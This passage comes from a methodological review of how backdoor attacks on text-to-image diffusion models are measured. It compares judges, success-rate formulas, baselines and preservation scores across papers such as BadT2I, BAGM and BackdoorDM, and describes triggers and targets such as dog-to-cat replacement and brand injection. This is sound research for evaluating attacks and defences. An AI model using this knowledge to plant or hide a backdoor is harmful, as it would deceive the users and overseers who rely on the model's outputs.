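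BackdoorDM's own results suggest that the ViT often misses objects that are in the picture. When Lin and colleagues gave five backdoored models prompts about dogs without the trigger, the ViT recognised a dog in only 48.5% to 54.0% of the pictures. Stable Diffusion is unlikely to leave out the dog half the time, so the dog probably often appeared with people and furniture, and the ViT labelled something else.

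CLIP maps images and texts into a common space, so the evaluator can write the labels. To judge BAGM, Vice and colleagues gave CLIP three options: the trigger class (such as a burger), the target brand (such as McDonald's), and anything else. An image counts as a success if the brand gets the highest probability. They call the share of successful images the vision-classification success rate.

CLIP computes the similarity between the image and each label. In its standard form, it multiplies these similarities by about 100 before converting them into probabilities. If an image has a similarity of 0.24 to the brand, 0.23 to the plain burger and 0.20 to the third label, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. A lead of 0.01 is therefore enough for a clear result, and rewording a label could easily reverse it.

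The judge and the generator may also share errors, because the judge was a clean copy of CLIP ViT-L/14 and Stable Diffusion uses that model's text encoder to process prompts. If CLIP associates a brand with red and yellow packaging, the generator may draw the packaging without a logo, and the judge may accept it.

Vice and colleagues also report an "attack confidence", the average probability that CLIP assigns to the brand. Like a success rate, it runs from 0 to 1, but the same confidence can correspond to different success rates. If CLIP assigns the brand a probability of 0.6 in every picture, the confidence is 0.6 and the success rate is 100%. If it assigns 1.0 in half of the pictures and 0.2 in the other half, the confidence is still 0.6 but the success rate is 50%.

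### Captions and questions

Vice and colleagues' other judge is BLIP, a model that writes captions. Their vision-language success rate counts an image as a success if the target appears in its caption. They limited each caption to the length of the original prompt and had BLIP pick the most probable word at each step.

A search for brand names in short captions will miss many logos. For example, "A cup of coffee on a wooden table" is a correct caption for a picture of a Starbucks cup, but it counts as a failed attack because it doesn't name the brand. The search should produce few false alarms, because a captioner seldom names a brand that isn't visible. The method would work better for the cat in the umbrella, since a caption usually names the main animal, though the search would also need to accept "kitten".

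Asking a direct question about the image avoids the problem of captions that omit details. *Tuning Just Enough* does this for two of its four kinds of target, using a version of BLIP that answers questions about images. For attacks that override the whole prompt, the question is whether the target scene is there. For attacks that change an action, such as whether a boy points at a dog or holds it, the question is whether the person is performing the target action on "the animal". The question doesn't name the species, so an error about the kind of animal doesn't affect the verdict on the action. For objects and styles, the paper fine-tunes CLIP into a yes/no classifier for each target, so its success rates come from two types of judge.

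BackdoorDM uses GPT-4o, a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in 2024, as its judge. GPT-4o receives the image, the prompt and the target, then writes a question and answers it. For the cat, the example question in its instructions is "Does this image contain any cat?" A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The evaluator describes an object or a style in words and supplies a patch as a picture, so the same judge can handle all three kinds of target without training.

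The example question is lenient because an image that shows a cat next to the dog it was supposed to replace still gets a yes. Lin and colleagues score the rest of the prompt separately, but they don't check whether the dog is gone. The verdict also depends on the instructions and the version of GPT-4o. Only OpenAI controls the version, so it may not be possible to repeat the evaluation later.

### Two verdicts on the same attacks

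BAGM shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Vice and colleagues attacked three text-to-image systems in three ways. The surface attack changes the prompt after the user has entered it, the shallow attack retrains the text encoder, and the deep attack retrains the network that makes the image. The results for two of the systems were:

| System | Attack | ASR by CLIP | ASR by caption |
|---|---|---|---|
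| Stable Diffusion | Surface | 0.4722 | 0.1181 |
| Stable Diffusion | Shallow | 0.8787 | 0.3940 |
| Stable Diffusion | Deep | 0.7567 | 0.2495 |
| Kandinsky | Surface | 0.6983 | 0.2045 |
| Kandinsky | Shallow | 0.6866 | 0.2509 |
| Kandinsky | Deep | 0.5984 | 0.2895 |

The shallow attack on Stable Diffusion succeeded nearly nine times in ten when measured with CLIP and four times in ten when measured with captions. The relative gap was widest on the third system, DeepFloyd-IF, where the deep attack had a success rate of 0.6678 with CLIP and 0.0777 with captions.

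The attacks rank in the same order under the CLIP and caption judges for Stable Diffusion, but in opposite orders for Kandinsky. Vice and colleagues write that the deep attack performed weakest on Kandinsky, which is true when judged by CLIP, but it performed best when judged by caption.

They also compare CLIP's classifications with those for the clean models. The shallow attack's rate on Stable Diffusion was 6.15 times the clean model's, which puts the clean rate at about 14%. The same calculation gives about 17% for Kandinsky and 22% for DeepFloyd-IF. These detections may not all be errors, since a clean model may well draw a Coca-Cola can when asked for a drink, but the backdoor didn't cause them. CLIP's average confidence rose from about 0.24 for clean Stable Diffusion to 0.8336 after the shallow attack, so the attack clearly had a large effect even though its exact success rate is in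 doubt.

(One of the published multiples doesn't fit. The surface attack on Stable Diffusion is listed at 2.30 times the clean rate, which would make that rate 21% instead of 14%. A multiple of 3.30 would agree with the other two.)

BackdoorDM makes a similar comparison for object replacement. Lin and colleagues ran five attacks that turn a dog into a cat and judged them with the ViT and GPT-4o. They also computed the CLIP similarity between each image and the target text, such as "A cat sits in an opened overturned umbrella". Two of the attacks adapt textual inversion and DreamBooth, which teach a generator a new subject from a few photographs. Textual inversion learns a new word for the subject, and DreamBooth retrains the model.

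| Attack | ASR by ViT (%) | ASR by GPT-4o (%) | CLIP score with target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | 95.4 | 96.8 | 23.88 |
| Textual inversion | 76.3 | 88.7 | 19.82 |
| DreamBooth | 43.3 | 51.3 | 21.72 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1 | 61.1 | 26.68 |
| BadT2I | 24.8 | 40.3 | 24.90 |

Lin and colleagues note that GPT-4o gives higher rates than the ViT but shows similar trends. This is mostly true, since the two judges' rankings match for the top two attacks and the last one. But EvilEdit and DreamBooth change places, so which of them appears more effective depends on the judge.

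BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor has three published success rates: 65.8% from Zhai and colleagues' classifier, 40.3% from GPT-4o and 24.8% from the ViT. The last two are for the same model, which Lin and colleagues backdoored themselves using a slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion. The change of judge may therefore not explain the whole difference between the first rate and the other two.

In *Personalization as a Shortcut* (2023), which introduced the textual inversion and DreamBooth attacks, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues nevertheless compare their own success rate of 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I. The lower figure is the average of the 65.8% and 73.0% that Zhai and colleagues published for BadT2I's two object targets, so it seems to come from Zhai and colleagues' classifiers and not from a new test with a common judge. Their ranking holds, because both attacks also beat BadT2I in BackdoorDM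 whether the ViT or GPT-4o is the judge, but the 30-point lead has no clear meaning.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

A simple formula shows how two judges can look at the same images and report such different rates:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the real successes the judge detects, and the second is the failures it wrongly accepts. Suppose an attack really succeeds 60% of the time. A lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 reports 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.61. A strict judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 reports 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.37.

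These are almost exactly GPT-4o's and the ViT's results for EvilEdit. The error rates are illustrative values chosen to match those results, not measurements of either model. Other values fit equally well, so the true rate cannot be determined from the two observed rates alone. If the true rate were 40%, for example, a judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.38 would also give 0.61, and one with 0.90 and 0.02 would give 0.37.

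The same two illustrative judges would report the following for other attacks:

| True rate | Lenient judge (0.95 and 0.10) | Strict judge (0.60 and 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

The lenient judge gives nearly correct success rates for strong attacks but almost triples the rate of the weakest one, because nearly all of that attack's outputs are failures and any of them can be miscounted as a success. This error matters most in tests of defences, which often check whether any of the backdoor is left. The strict judge underestimates success rates instead, and could make a dangerous attack look mediocre.

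If an evaluator knows both error rates, solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the lenient judge, this is (0.61 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.60. For the strict judge, it is (0.37 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 0.60. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

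The correction becomes unstable when the sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.45, an error of 3 percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of 30 points in the corrected one. If the two rates are equal, the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. Errors in the estimated sensitivity also distort the corrected rate. If the evaluator believed the strict judge's sensitivity was 0.55 when it was really 0.60, the corrected rate would be 0.66 instead of 0.60.

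The evaluator must also measure the classifier's error rates on generated images, not just on photographs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on faces, the classifier recognised 89.62% of genuine test photographs from the target class, which is a direct measurement of its sensitivity. Yet one of their attacks had a success rate of 96.90%. Putting these figures into the correction gives a true rate above 100%, whatever the false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues attribute the high success rate to the generated faces being closer to the training data than the test photographs were. If so, the generated faces were easier to classify, and the sensitivity for photographs did not apply to them.

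### Why the ranking can change

If a judge's error rates were the same for every attack, they would distort the measured success rates but not change the ranking, as long as the judge's sensitivity was higher than its false-positive rate. The measured rate would then rise whenever the true rate rose. Two such judges would therefore rank any set of attacks in the same order, even if their measured success rates differed for every attack.

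So when EvilEdit and DreamBooth swap ranks, at least one judge's error rates must differ between the two attacks, unless the swap is due to chance. That is unlikely if each rate comes from about 1,000 images, because the gaps are 6 points in one direction and 10 in the other. The same reasoning applies to the reversed order on Kandinsky.

BackdoorDM's results suggest where the errors differ. The attack success rate measured with the ViT is 99% of the rate measured with GPT-4o for the hidden-prompt attack, 86% for textual inversion, 84% for DreamBooth, 62% for BadT2I and 61% for EvilEdit. The attacks fall in the same order on the benchmark's separate preservation score, from the one that keeps the least of the original scene to the one that keeps the most.

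The pattern makes sense for a judge that gives one label per picture. In Lin and colleagues' version of the hidden-prompt attack, the hidden text is "A photo of a cat", so the outputs tend to show little besides a cat for the ViT to label. EvilEdit leaves the cat among the sofas and umbrellas of the original prompt, where the ViT often seems to miss it. An attack would then score lower for keeping the scene intact, which is what an attacker who wants to avoid notice would try to do.

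Five attacks is a small sample, and part of the pattern may be due to GPT-4o. An attack that preserves more of the scene may also leave more pictures with both a dog and a cat. GPT-4o should accept these when asked about "any cat", while the ViT has to assign one label. Separating the two explanations would require looking at the pictures on which the judges disagree.

To correct for a judge's errors, an evaluator would have to estimate its error rates separately for each attack. The ViT detected only about half of the dogs in ordinary scenes, but it detected cats in 95.4% of the hidden-prompt attack's outputs, so its sensitivity on those outputs must have been far higher.

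### Why a CLIP score is not a success rate

The last column of BackdoorDM's table ranks the five attacks differently again. EvilEdit comes first, BadT2I rises from last on both success rates to second, and textual inversion falls from second to last.

A CLIP score is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, one that CLIP computes from the image and one that it computes from the text:

CLIP score = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

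Here a represents the image and b the text. The result measures how closely the two match. It can range from −1 to 1, and Lin and colleagues multiply it by 100. EvilEdit's score of 26.68 doesn't mean that 26.68% of its images show a cat, and a score of 13 would not mean that an attack was half as successful.

The CLIP score also depends on the whole sentence. A picture of a dog in an umbrella is a complete failure for the attack, but it matches "A cat sits in an opened overturned umbrella" in everything except the animal. A plain photograph of a cat contains the target but no umbrella. This probably explains why BadT2I, which produced a cat in 40.3% of its images according to GPT-4o, got a higher CLIP score than the hidden-prompt attack, which produced one in 96.8%. The score combines success and preservation, and a reader cannot tell how much each contributed.

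Zhai and colleagues reported CLIP scores separately from the ASR, which is more careful than relying on a single number. They compared each triggered image with both the target text and the original text. A working backdoor should raise the score for the target text and lower the score for the original. They also generated images from the target text with a clean model to show how high the target-text score would be if the attack worked perfectly.

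With such reference points, a CLIP score can be used to estimate a success rate. Suppose that successful images have an average similarity of 0.27 to the target text and failed ones 0.23. If an attack scores 0.25, half of its images may be successes. This calculation is the same as the correction for judge errors and is unstable for the same reason. The two reference points are so close that an error of 0.01 in the score changes the estimate by 25 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that every image is either a typical success or a typical failure, but an attack that always produced a creature halfway between a dog and a cat could score 0.25 too.

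Papers need to describe their reference scores clearly. For object replacement on Stable Diffusion 3, *Tuning Just Enough* lists a CLIP score of 26.77 for the clean model and 26.93 for an attack with a 100% success rate, but doesn't explain which prompt the clean model received. If it was the target prompt, the attack did as well as it could, but if it was the triggered prompt, the score barely changes when the attack replaces a dog with another object.

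Some papers apply a threshold to the similarity to get a yes/no verdict. This gives an actual rate, but, as with MSE, changing the threshold can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

A threshold also can't be interpreted without knowing what was compared. In their attack on ControlNet, Lapid and Dubin required a CLIP similarity above 0.7 between the output and a reference image. Two similar images can easily reach that value. Similarities between images and texts are much lower, and the best average in BackdoorDM's table is 0.2668 before it is multiplied by 100. With a threshold of 0.7 against the target text, practically every attack in the table would have a success rate of zero.

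A thresholded CLIP score also differs from Vice and colleagues' use of CLIP, although both results are called ASR. They assign each image the best match of three labels, so an image can succeed with a low similarity to the brand if its similarity to the other two labels is even lower. A threshold would reject that image. It would also accept an image that resembles the plain burger more than the brand, as long as the similarity to the brand is high enough.

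## Prompts, models and sample sizes behind a success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the prompts in one test, run on one generator with one set of settings. Changing any of these can change the rate, even if the same judge scores every image. A rate based on a small number of images can also be off by several percentage points by chance.

### Which prompts go into the test

Zhai et al., Vice et al. and Lin et al. took their test prompts from COCO's captions. For the backdoor that turns dogs into cats, Zhai et al. kept captions that mention a dog. Vice et al. looked for captions that mention burgers, coffee or drinks.

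Other tests use much simpler prompts. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on sets of 10 or 15 image classes with prompts of the form "A photo of a [class name]". They added a pattern to some pictures of other classes and mislabelled those pictures, for example as garbage trucks. The ordinary prompt "A photo of a garbage truck" then activated the backdoor, and in one test 73.4% of 1,000 images generated from it contained the pattern. Lin and colleagues tested this attack, which they call BiBadDiff, with richer captions and found a success rate of only 34.1%.

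Lin and colleagues suggest the prompts as a possible reason, but the comparison can't confirm this because the judge and the training data also changed. Pan and colleagues sorted the images with a ResNet-50 classifier they had trained, while the benchmark used GPT-4o. The benchmark's BiBadDiff model also had an accuracy of only 19.48% on clean prompts, while every other attack on the same generator scored at least 70%. The model might well have failed on full captions because it was trained on a short template, but damage during training could also explain the failure.

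Lin and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by replacing words in the prompts with synonyms. Success rates rose by as much as 43.0 percentage points and fell by as much as 48.7. The largest gap between neighbouring attacks in their object-replacement ranking is under 28 points, so a change of wording could easily reorder the ranking. A fall makes sense if a backdoor learned to react to particular words, but a large rise is harder to explain.

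The position of the trigger can matter as much as the words around it. In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as the trigger and trained the model to respond only when the whole phrase came first in the prompt. An evaluator who put the phrase in the middle would find almost no successes and might conclude that the backdoor had failed.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the trigger as a combination of subject, action, object and scene, which a user can express in many ways. They report a success rate of 100% on the datasets they evaluated. They also show mathematically that the model should respond similarly to prompts with similar encodings, and that the effect should weaken as a prompt moves away from the trigger's meaning. The success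 rate therefore depends on how much the test paraphrases differ from those used in training. Ordinary captions would be of little use as test prompts, because hardly any would contain the full combination.

Small details of prompt preparation can also affect the success rate. To compare BAGM with earlier attacks, Vice and colleagues searched COCO captions for "cat", "tree" and "bike" and replaced each with a rare string, such as "C47" for "cat". They describe this as replacing a sub-string, which, taken literally, would also turn "catcher" into "C47cher" and "street" into "s7R33t". Those altered words might not activate the backdoor. The attack still succeeded in 87.02% of 1,600 images, close to the 87.87% they found with natural trigger words, so any reduction from this was probably small.

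A deployed system may also edit prompts before they reach the generator. Zhai and colleagues tested this with ONION, a defence that uses a language model to detect and remove out-of-place words. For one patch, the attack's success rate fell from 97.8% to 82.2%, 65.7% or 17.8%, depending on how aggressively ONION removed words. The strictest setting also disrupted the meaning of the prompts and clearly reduced image quality.

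### The generator and its settings

Lin and colleagues repeated most of their text-to-image attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, again with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack | Target type | ASR on version 1.5 (%) | ASR on version 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | Replaced object | 96.8 | 83.7 |
| EvilEdit | Replaced object | 61.1 | 52.6 |
| DreamBooth | Replaced object | 51.3 | 4.4 |
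| BadT2I | Replaced object | 40.3 | 8.3 |
| Hidden attribute (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | Added style | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| BadT2I | Added style | 91.3 | 89.8 |

The style attacks barely changed, but the object attacks lost between 8.5 and 46.9 points. DreamBooth was 11 points ahead of BadT2I's object attack on version 1.5 and about 4 points behind it on version 2.0. (The table omits textual inversion and BadT2I's patch attack. Lin and colleagues list identical figures for both on version 2.0, a success rate of 67.7% and a preservation score of 67.09, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

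These results don't establish that Stable Diffusion 2.0 resists object backdoors, because an attacker has to plant the backdoor separately in each generator, and training settings that suit one version may be too weak for another. The newer models still worked after the attack, since BadT2I's object attack left their clean accuracy at 85.42%, compared with 83.94% on version 1.5.

BAGM's surface attack involves no training, because it only changes the prompt after the user enters it. Measured with CLIP, it succeeded in 47.22% of images on Stable Diffusion, 69.83% on Kandinsky and 87.51% on DeepFloyd-IF. Vice and colleagues infer that DeepFloyd-IF had already learned the brands from its original training data. That is plausible, but the model also uses a different kind of text encoder and may follow prompts more closely.

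Sampler settings can change the outcome on a single generator, as BadDiffusion's much larger MSE with the DDIM sampler showed. For a trigger in the prompt, another setting to consider is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

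prediction = ε(no prompt) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and s is the guidance scale. If the prompt contains the trigger, a higher s amplifies the influence of both the trigger and the other words, so it could raise the success rate of a weak backdoor. Pan and colleagues set s to 5 in their main experiments. A paper that used 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, would test the attack under different conditions.

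### Subtracting the baseline rate

The baseline rate is how often the judge reports the target without the backdoor. For BAGM's brands on Stable Diffusion, it was about 0.143.

Let b be the baseline and e the share of the remaining images that the backdoor converts into successes. If the backdoor never removes a target that would have appeared anyway, then:

ASR = b + e × (1 − b)

Solving for e gives the excess rate:

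excess rate = (ASR − b) / (1 − b)

For BAGM's shallow attack on Stable Diffusion, the corrected success rate is (0.8787 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) ≈ 0.86. Toxicologists use the same correction, called Abbott's formula, to account for insects in a pesticide trial that would have died without the pesticide.

Vice and colleagues report multiples of the clean rate instead, and these can mislead:

| System | Attack | ASR | Baseline | Multiple of baseline | Excess rate |
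|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Shallow | 0.8787 | 0.143 | 6.15 | 0.86 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Surface | 0.8751 | 0.219 | 3.99 | 0.84 |
| Kandinsky | Surface | 0.6983 | 0.167 | 4.19 | 0.64 |

The attack on Kandinsky looks slightly stronger than the one on DeepFloyd-IF when measured by its multiple, although it converted far fewer images. A success rate can't exceed 1, so the multiple can't exceed 1 / b, which is 7 for Stable Diffusion but only about 4.5 for DeepFloyd-IF. Vice and colleagues' summary says that their backdoors increase the bias towards the target more than fivefold, but no attack on DeepFloyd-IF could have produced an increase that large.

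The baseline makes little difference to the measured success of a strong attack, but it can determine whether a weak attack worked at all. If an evaluator finds the target in 14 of 100 clean images, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%. Across that range, an attack with an ASR of 0.88 has an excess rate between 0.85 and 0.87, while an attack with an ASR of 0.20 could have an excess rate anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.13.

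Some COCO captions that mention a dog also mention a cat, and a clean model would correctly draw both. If GPT-4o answers yes for any image that contains a cat, a clean model could score a few per cent, so DreamBooth's 4.4% on Stable Diffusion 2.0 may be no higher than the baseline.

The baseline should come from a clean model given the same prompts, including the trigger. Using the backdoored model without the trigger would count accidental activations as part of the baseline. In Zhai and colleagues' first attempt with "I love diffusion", for example, the patch appeared even when a prompt contained only some of those words. Accidental activations make the backdoor easier to notice, but subtracting them would make the attack look less effective.

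### How much a rate can vary by chance

If an attack succeeds in 90 of 100 images, its rate in a much larger test would probably not be exactly 90%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval works well for proportions, even near 0% and 100%:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

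Here p is the observed rate, n the number of independent images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For an observed rate of 90%, it gives:

| Successes | Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 | 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| 9,000 | 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

The human success rates in *Awakening the Hydra* come from 100 images per model, so each has an uncertainty of several percentage points. An evaluator needs about 3,200 images per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attacks that succeed 90% and 92% of the time. Even with 100 successes in 100 images, the confidence interval runs from 96% to 100%, and with 20 in 20, it starts at 84%.

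Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for a success rate if a paper omits the number of images, and Lin and colleagues don't state it. Their rates are all whole tenths of a per cent, which would fit 1,000 images per rate. If they used that many, the interval would be about 7% to 10% for BadT2I's 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and about 3% to 6% for DreamBooth's 4.4%. Chance variation between images would then be unlikely to explain the gap.

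Sample size also affects how to read one of Zhai and colleagues' results. They planted a patch, an object and a style backdoor in a single model, each with its own trigger, and found success rates similar to those of the separate attacks. The object backdoor's success rate was 61.8%, compared with 65.8% when it was planted alone. This 4-point difference could just about be chance if each test used 1,000 images, but would almost certainly be real if each used 10,000.

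### Why more seeds are not more prompts

Evaluators often generate several images from each prompt, changing only the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. This makes a test set look larger than it is. Suppose a backdoor always works on nine prompts and never on a tenth. With 100 seeds per prompt, the evaluator counts 900 successes in 1,000 images and calculates a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%. But the test contains only ten prompts, and nine successes out of ten give an interval of 60% to 98%.

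Real cases are usually less extreme, because the seed has some influence. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of images per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the verdicts for one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 prompts, 10 seeds each and a ρ of 0.5, the 1,000 images give about as much information as 182 independent ones. For a rate of 90%, the interval widens to 85% to 94%.

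Using a thousand different prompts with one seed each would take the same compute and show more about how the attack performs on new prompts. COCO has about five captions for each photograph, so two different captions in a test may describe the same one.

Ten thousand images from one backdoored generator give a precise success rate for that generator, but a second training run with the same method might produce a stronger or weaker backdoor. Measuring that variation requires several runs. Without them, Lin and colleagues' 4.4% for DreamBooth could come from a run that happened to produce an unusually weak backdoor, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

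### Weak cases inside an average

Averaging over triggers or targets can hide large differences. Zhai and colleagues list a separate rate for each of BadT2I's eight targets:

| Target | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Patch: the letter M | 98.8 |
| Patch: a landscape | 97.8 |
| Patch: a smiling face | 88.5 |
| Style: black-and-white photograph | 75.7 |
| Object: motorbike to bicycle | 73.0 |
| Object: dog to cat | 65.8 |
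| Style: oil painting | 64.9 |
| Style: watercolour | 60.1 |

The average is 78%, but five of the eight targets have success rates at least 12 points above or below it. The average also depends on how many targets of each type the test includes. Replacing the watercolour with a fourth patch that works 98% of the time would raise the average to 83% without any improvement in the attack.

In their main results, Vice and colleagues report one rate per attack, combining results for three triggers that each have their own brand. Suppose the shallow attack on Stable Diffusion had succeeded in 98% of images for burgers, 98% for coffee and 68% for drinks, while the clean model's rates were 4%, 4% and 35%. The averages would be 88% and about 14%, almost the same as the published result, and would give an excess rate of 0.86. For drinks alone, the excess rate would be (0.68 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.51,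 so the backdoor would have added the brand to only about half of the drink images that would not have shown it anyway.

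## Measuring what the backdoor leaves unchanged

A backdoor that turns every dog into a cat has a success rate of 100% even if it also removes an umbrella the prompt asked for. To find out what else the attack changed, an evaluator has to test three things: how much of the prompt's other content survives when the trigger is present (preservation), how well the model works on prompts without the trigger (clean performance), and whether there are side effects on prompts that resemble the trigger or the target. An average over ordinary prompts can hide these side effects. Papers often merge the three under a word such as "utility" or "stealthiness", even though a model can pass one test and fail another.

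### Does the rest of the prompt survive?

Vice and colleagues wanted the burger to stay in the picture when their backdoor, BAGM, added a brand. They check this with a score they call robustness, which uses the same three CLIP labels as their success rate:

ρ = (images that CLIP assigns to the trigger class or the target) / N

The shallow attack on Stable Diffusion scored 0.9493, and scores across all three systems ranged from 0.8727 to 0.9943. Vice and colleagues conclude that the backdoored models retain what they learned about the original subject.

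The score can't support that conclusion, because it counts every successful attack as preservation. CLIP would probably assign a picture of a McDonald's sign to the brand, which would raise ρ even if the picture showed no burger. Clean Stable Diffusion scores only about 0.75, so the shallow attack oddly appears to improve preservation by 27%. CLIP may recognise branded products more easily than the food in an ordinary scene. Subtracting the attack success rate from ρ leaves 0.07 for the shallow attack and 0.40 for the surface attack. These are the shares of images that CLIP classified as an ordinary burger, coffee or drink, which means that the attack failed. The score also ignores everything else in the prompt, such as the person holding the burger.

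Lin and colleagues introduced the preservation success rate to measure how well an image matches the parts of the prompt that the backdoor isn't supposed to change. GPT-4o answers yes/no questions about those parts, and the score is the percentage of yes answers. For prompts without the trigger, they compute a clean accuracy in the same way, with questions about the whole prompt.

| Attack | Target type | Preservation (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
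|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | Replaced object | 5.50 | 83.41 |
| Textual inversion | Replaced object | 30.34 | 84.27 |
| DreamBooth | Replaced object | 60.22 | 70.87 |
| BadT2I | Replaced object | 82.19 | 83.94 |
| EvilEdit | Replaced object | 85.25 | 83.01 |
| BiBadDiff | Added patch | 25.72 | 19.48 |
| BadT2I | Added patch | 89.69 | 84.51 |
| Hidden attribute (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | Added style | 65.92 | 86.18 |
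| BadT2I | Added style | 90.68 | 84.82 |

The hidden-prompt attack has a success rate of 96.8% according to GPT-4o, but it preserves only 5.5% of the other content. EvilEdit has a lower success rate, 61.1%, but preserves 85.25% of that content.

EvilEdit may have lost almost nothing from each scene, rather than 15%, because these models leave out about a sixth of what the prompt asks for even without a trigger. BiBadDiff's low preservation score is also misleading. The model follows clean prompts even less well, so the trigger is probably not the cause. A fair baseline would come from asking the preservation questions about images that a clean model generates from the same prompts.

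BadT2I's patch attack gives a rough idea of the measurement error. Its preservation score is 5 points higher than its clean accuracy, although GPT-4o is instructed to write the same kind of questions for both. Pasting a patch into the corner is unlikely to make the model follow prompts better, so the gap probably comes from differences in the questions, prompts or images. The 3-point difference between EvilEdit and BadT2I's object attack could have the same cause.

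Failed attacks can also raise the preservation score. If the backdoor doesn't activate and the model draws a dog in an umbrella, GPT-4o will still find the umbrella, so an attack that never worked would score about as well as a clean model. Separate averages also can't show how often one picture contains the cat and the umbrella together. If 61% of the images show the cat and 85% keep the whole scene, the share that does both could be anywhere from 46% to 61%. Counting those images directly would give the exact share.

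Whether preservation matters depends on the attacker's aim. Lin and colleagues list it as not applicable to fixed-image targets, where an umbrella still visible in the output would mean the attack had failed. The hidden-prompt attack arguably belongs in the same group, since its inventors wanted to remove the umbrella.

### When a whole-image score misses the change

CLIP similarity between the image and the original prompt looks like a simpler test of preservation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, a method for detecting triggered prompts from a model's outputs, measured it for several attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

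| Attack | Similarity without trigger | Similarity with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.3158 | 0.2129 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.2920 | 0.1979 |
| Hidden prompt | 0.3183 | 0.2506 |
| EvilEdit | 0.3167 | 0.2768 |
| Hidden attribute, black-and-white | 0.3199 | 0.2917 |
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.3206 | 0.3046 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white | 0.3206 | 0.3190 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.3206 | 0.3203 |

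The similarity between the image and the prompt falls sharply when the attack discards most of the scene. It falls by only 0.016 when BadT2I replaces the requested animal with a cat, because the rest of the image still matches the prompt. The patch attack lowers it by only 0.0003, although the patch is plainly visible. When Li and colleagues tried to detect the patch attack by flagging images with low similarity, they caught 44% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 50% of the clean ones.

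High similarity to the original prompt is therefore weak evidence that the picture is intact, because it can also mean that the backdoor did nothing. EvilEdit loses more similarity than BadT2I even though it preserves at least as much of the scene in BackdoorDM, probably because it replaces the dog more often.

### Four measures of clean performance

Nearly every paper measures clean performance, most often with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The evaluator feeds a set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records the activity inside the network as a list of features for each image. FID compares the two sets of features:

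FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID doesn't use the prompts. A model that drew boats when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for boats could have the same FID as one that drew both correctly. The clean CLIP score can reveal this error because it measures the similarity between each image and its prompt.

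LPIPS compares individual images. The evaluator gives the clean and the backdoored model the same prompt and the same starting noise, then measures the distance between the two outputs using neural network features. Identical images score 0.

Vice and colleagues measure the "change in utility" on prompts without the trigger. They average the probability that CLIP assigns to the original caption for each model, then take the absolute difference between the clean and backdoored models. The largest change was 0.0409, for the shallow attack on DeepFloyd-IF. The change for the surface attack is exactly 0 because that attack doesn't alter the model. The absolute value doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, and averaging first lets gains on some prompts cancel losses on others, so the change in utility would be 0 if half the prompts gained 0.2 and half lost 0.2.

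### Where the clean measures disagree

Lin and colleagues report five clean measures for the object-replacement attacks:

| Attack | FID | LPIPS | Clean CLIP score | Accuracy by GPT-4o (%) | Accuracy by ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 0.1783 | 27.32 | 83.01 | 49.2 |
| BadT2I | 17.95 | 0.2133 | 27.30 | 83.94 | 54.0 |
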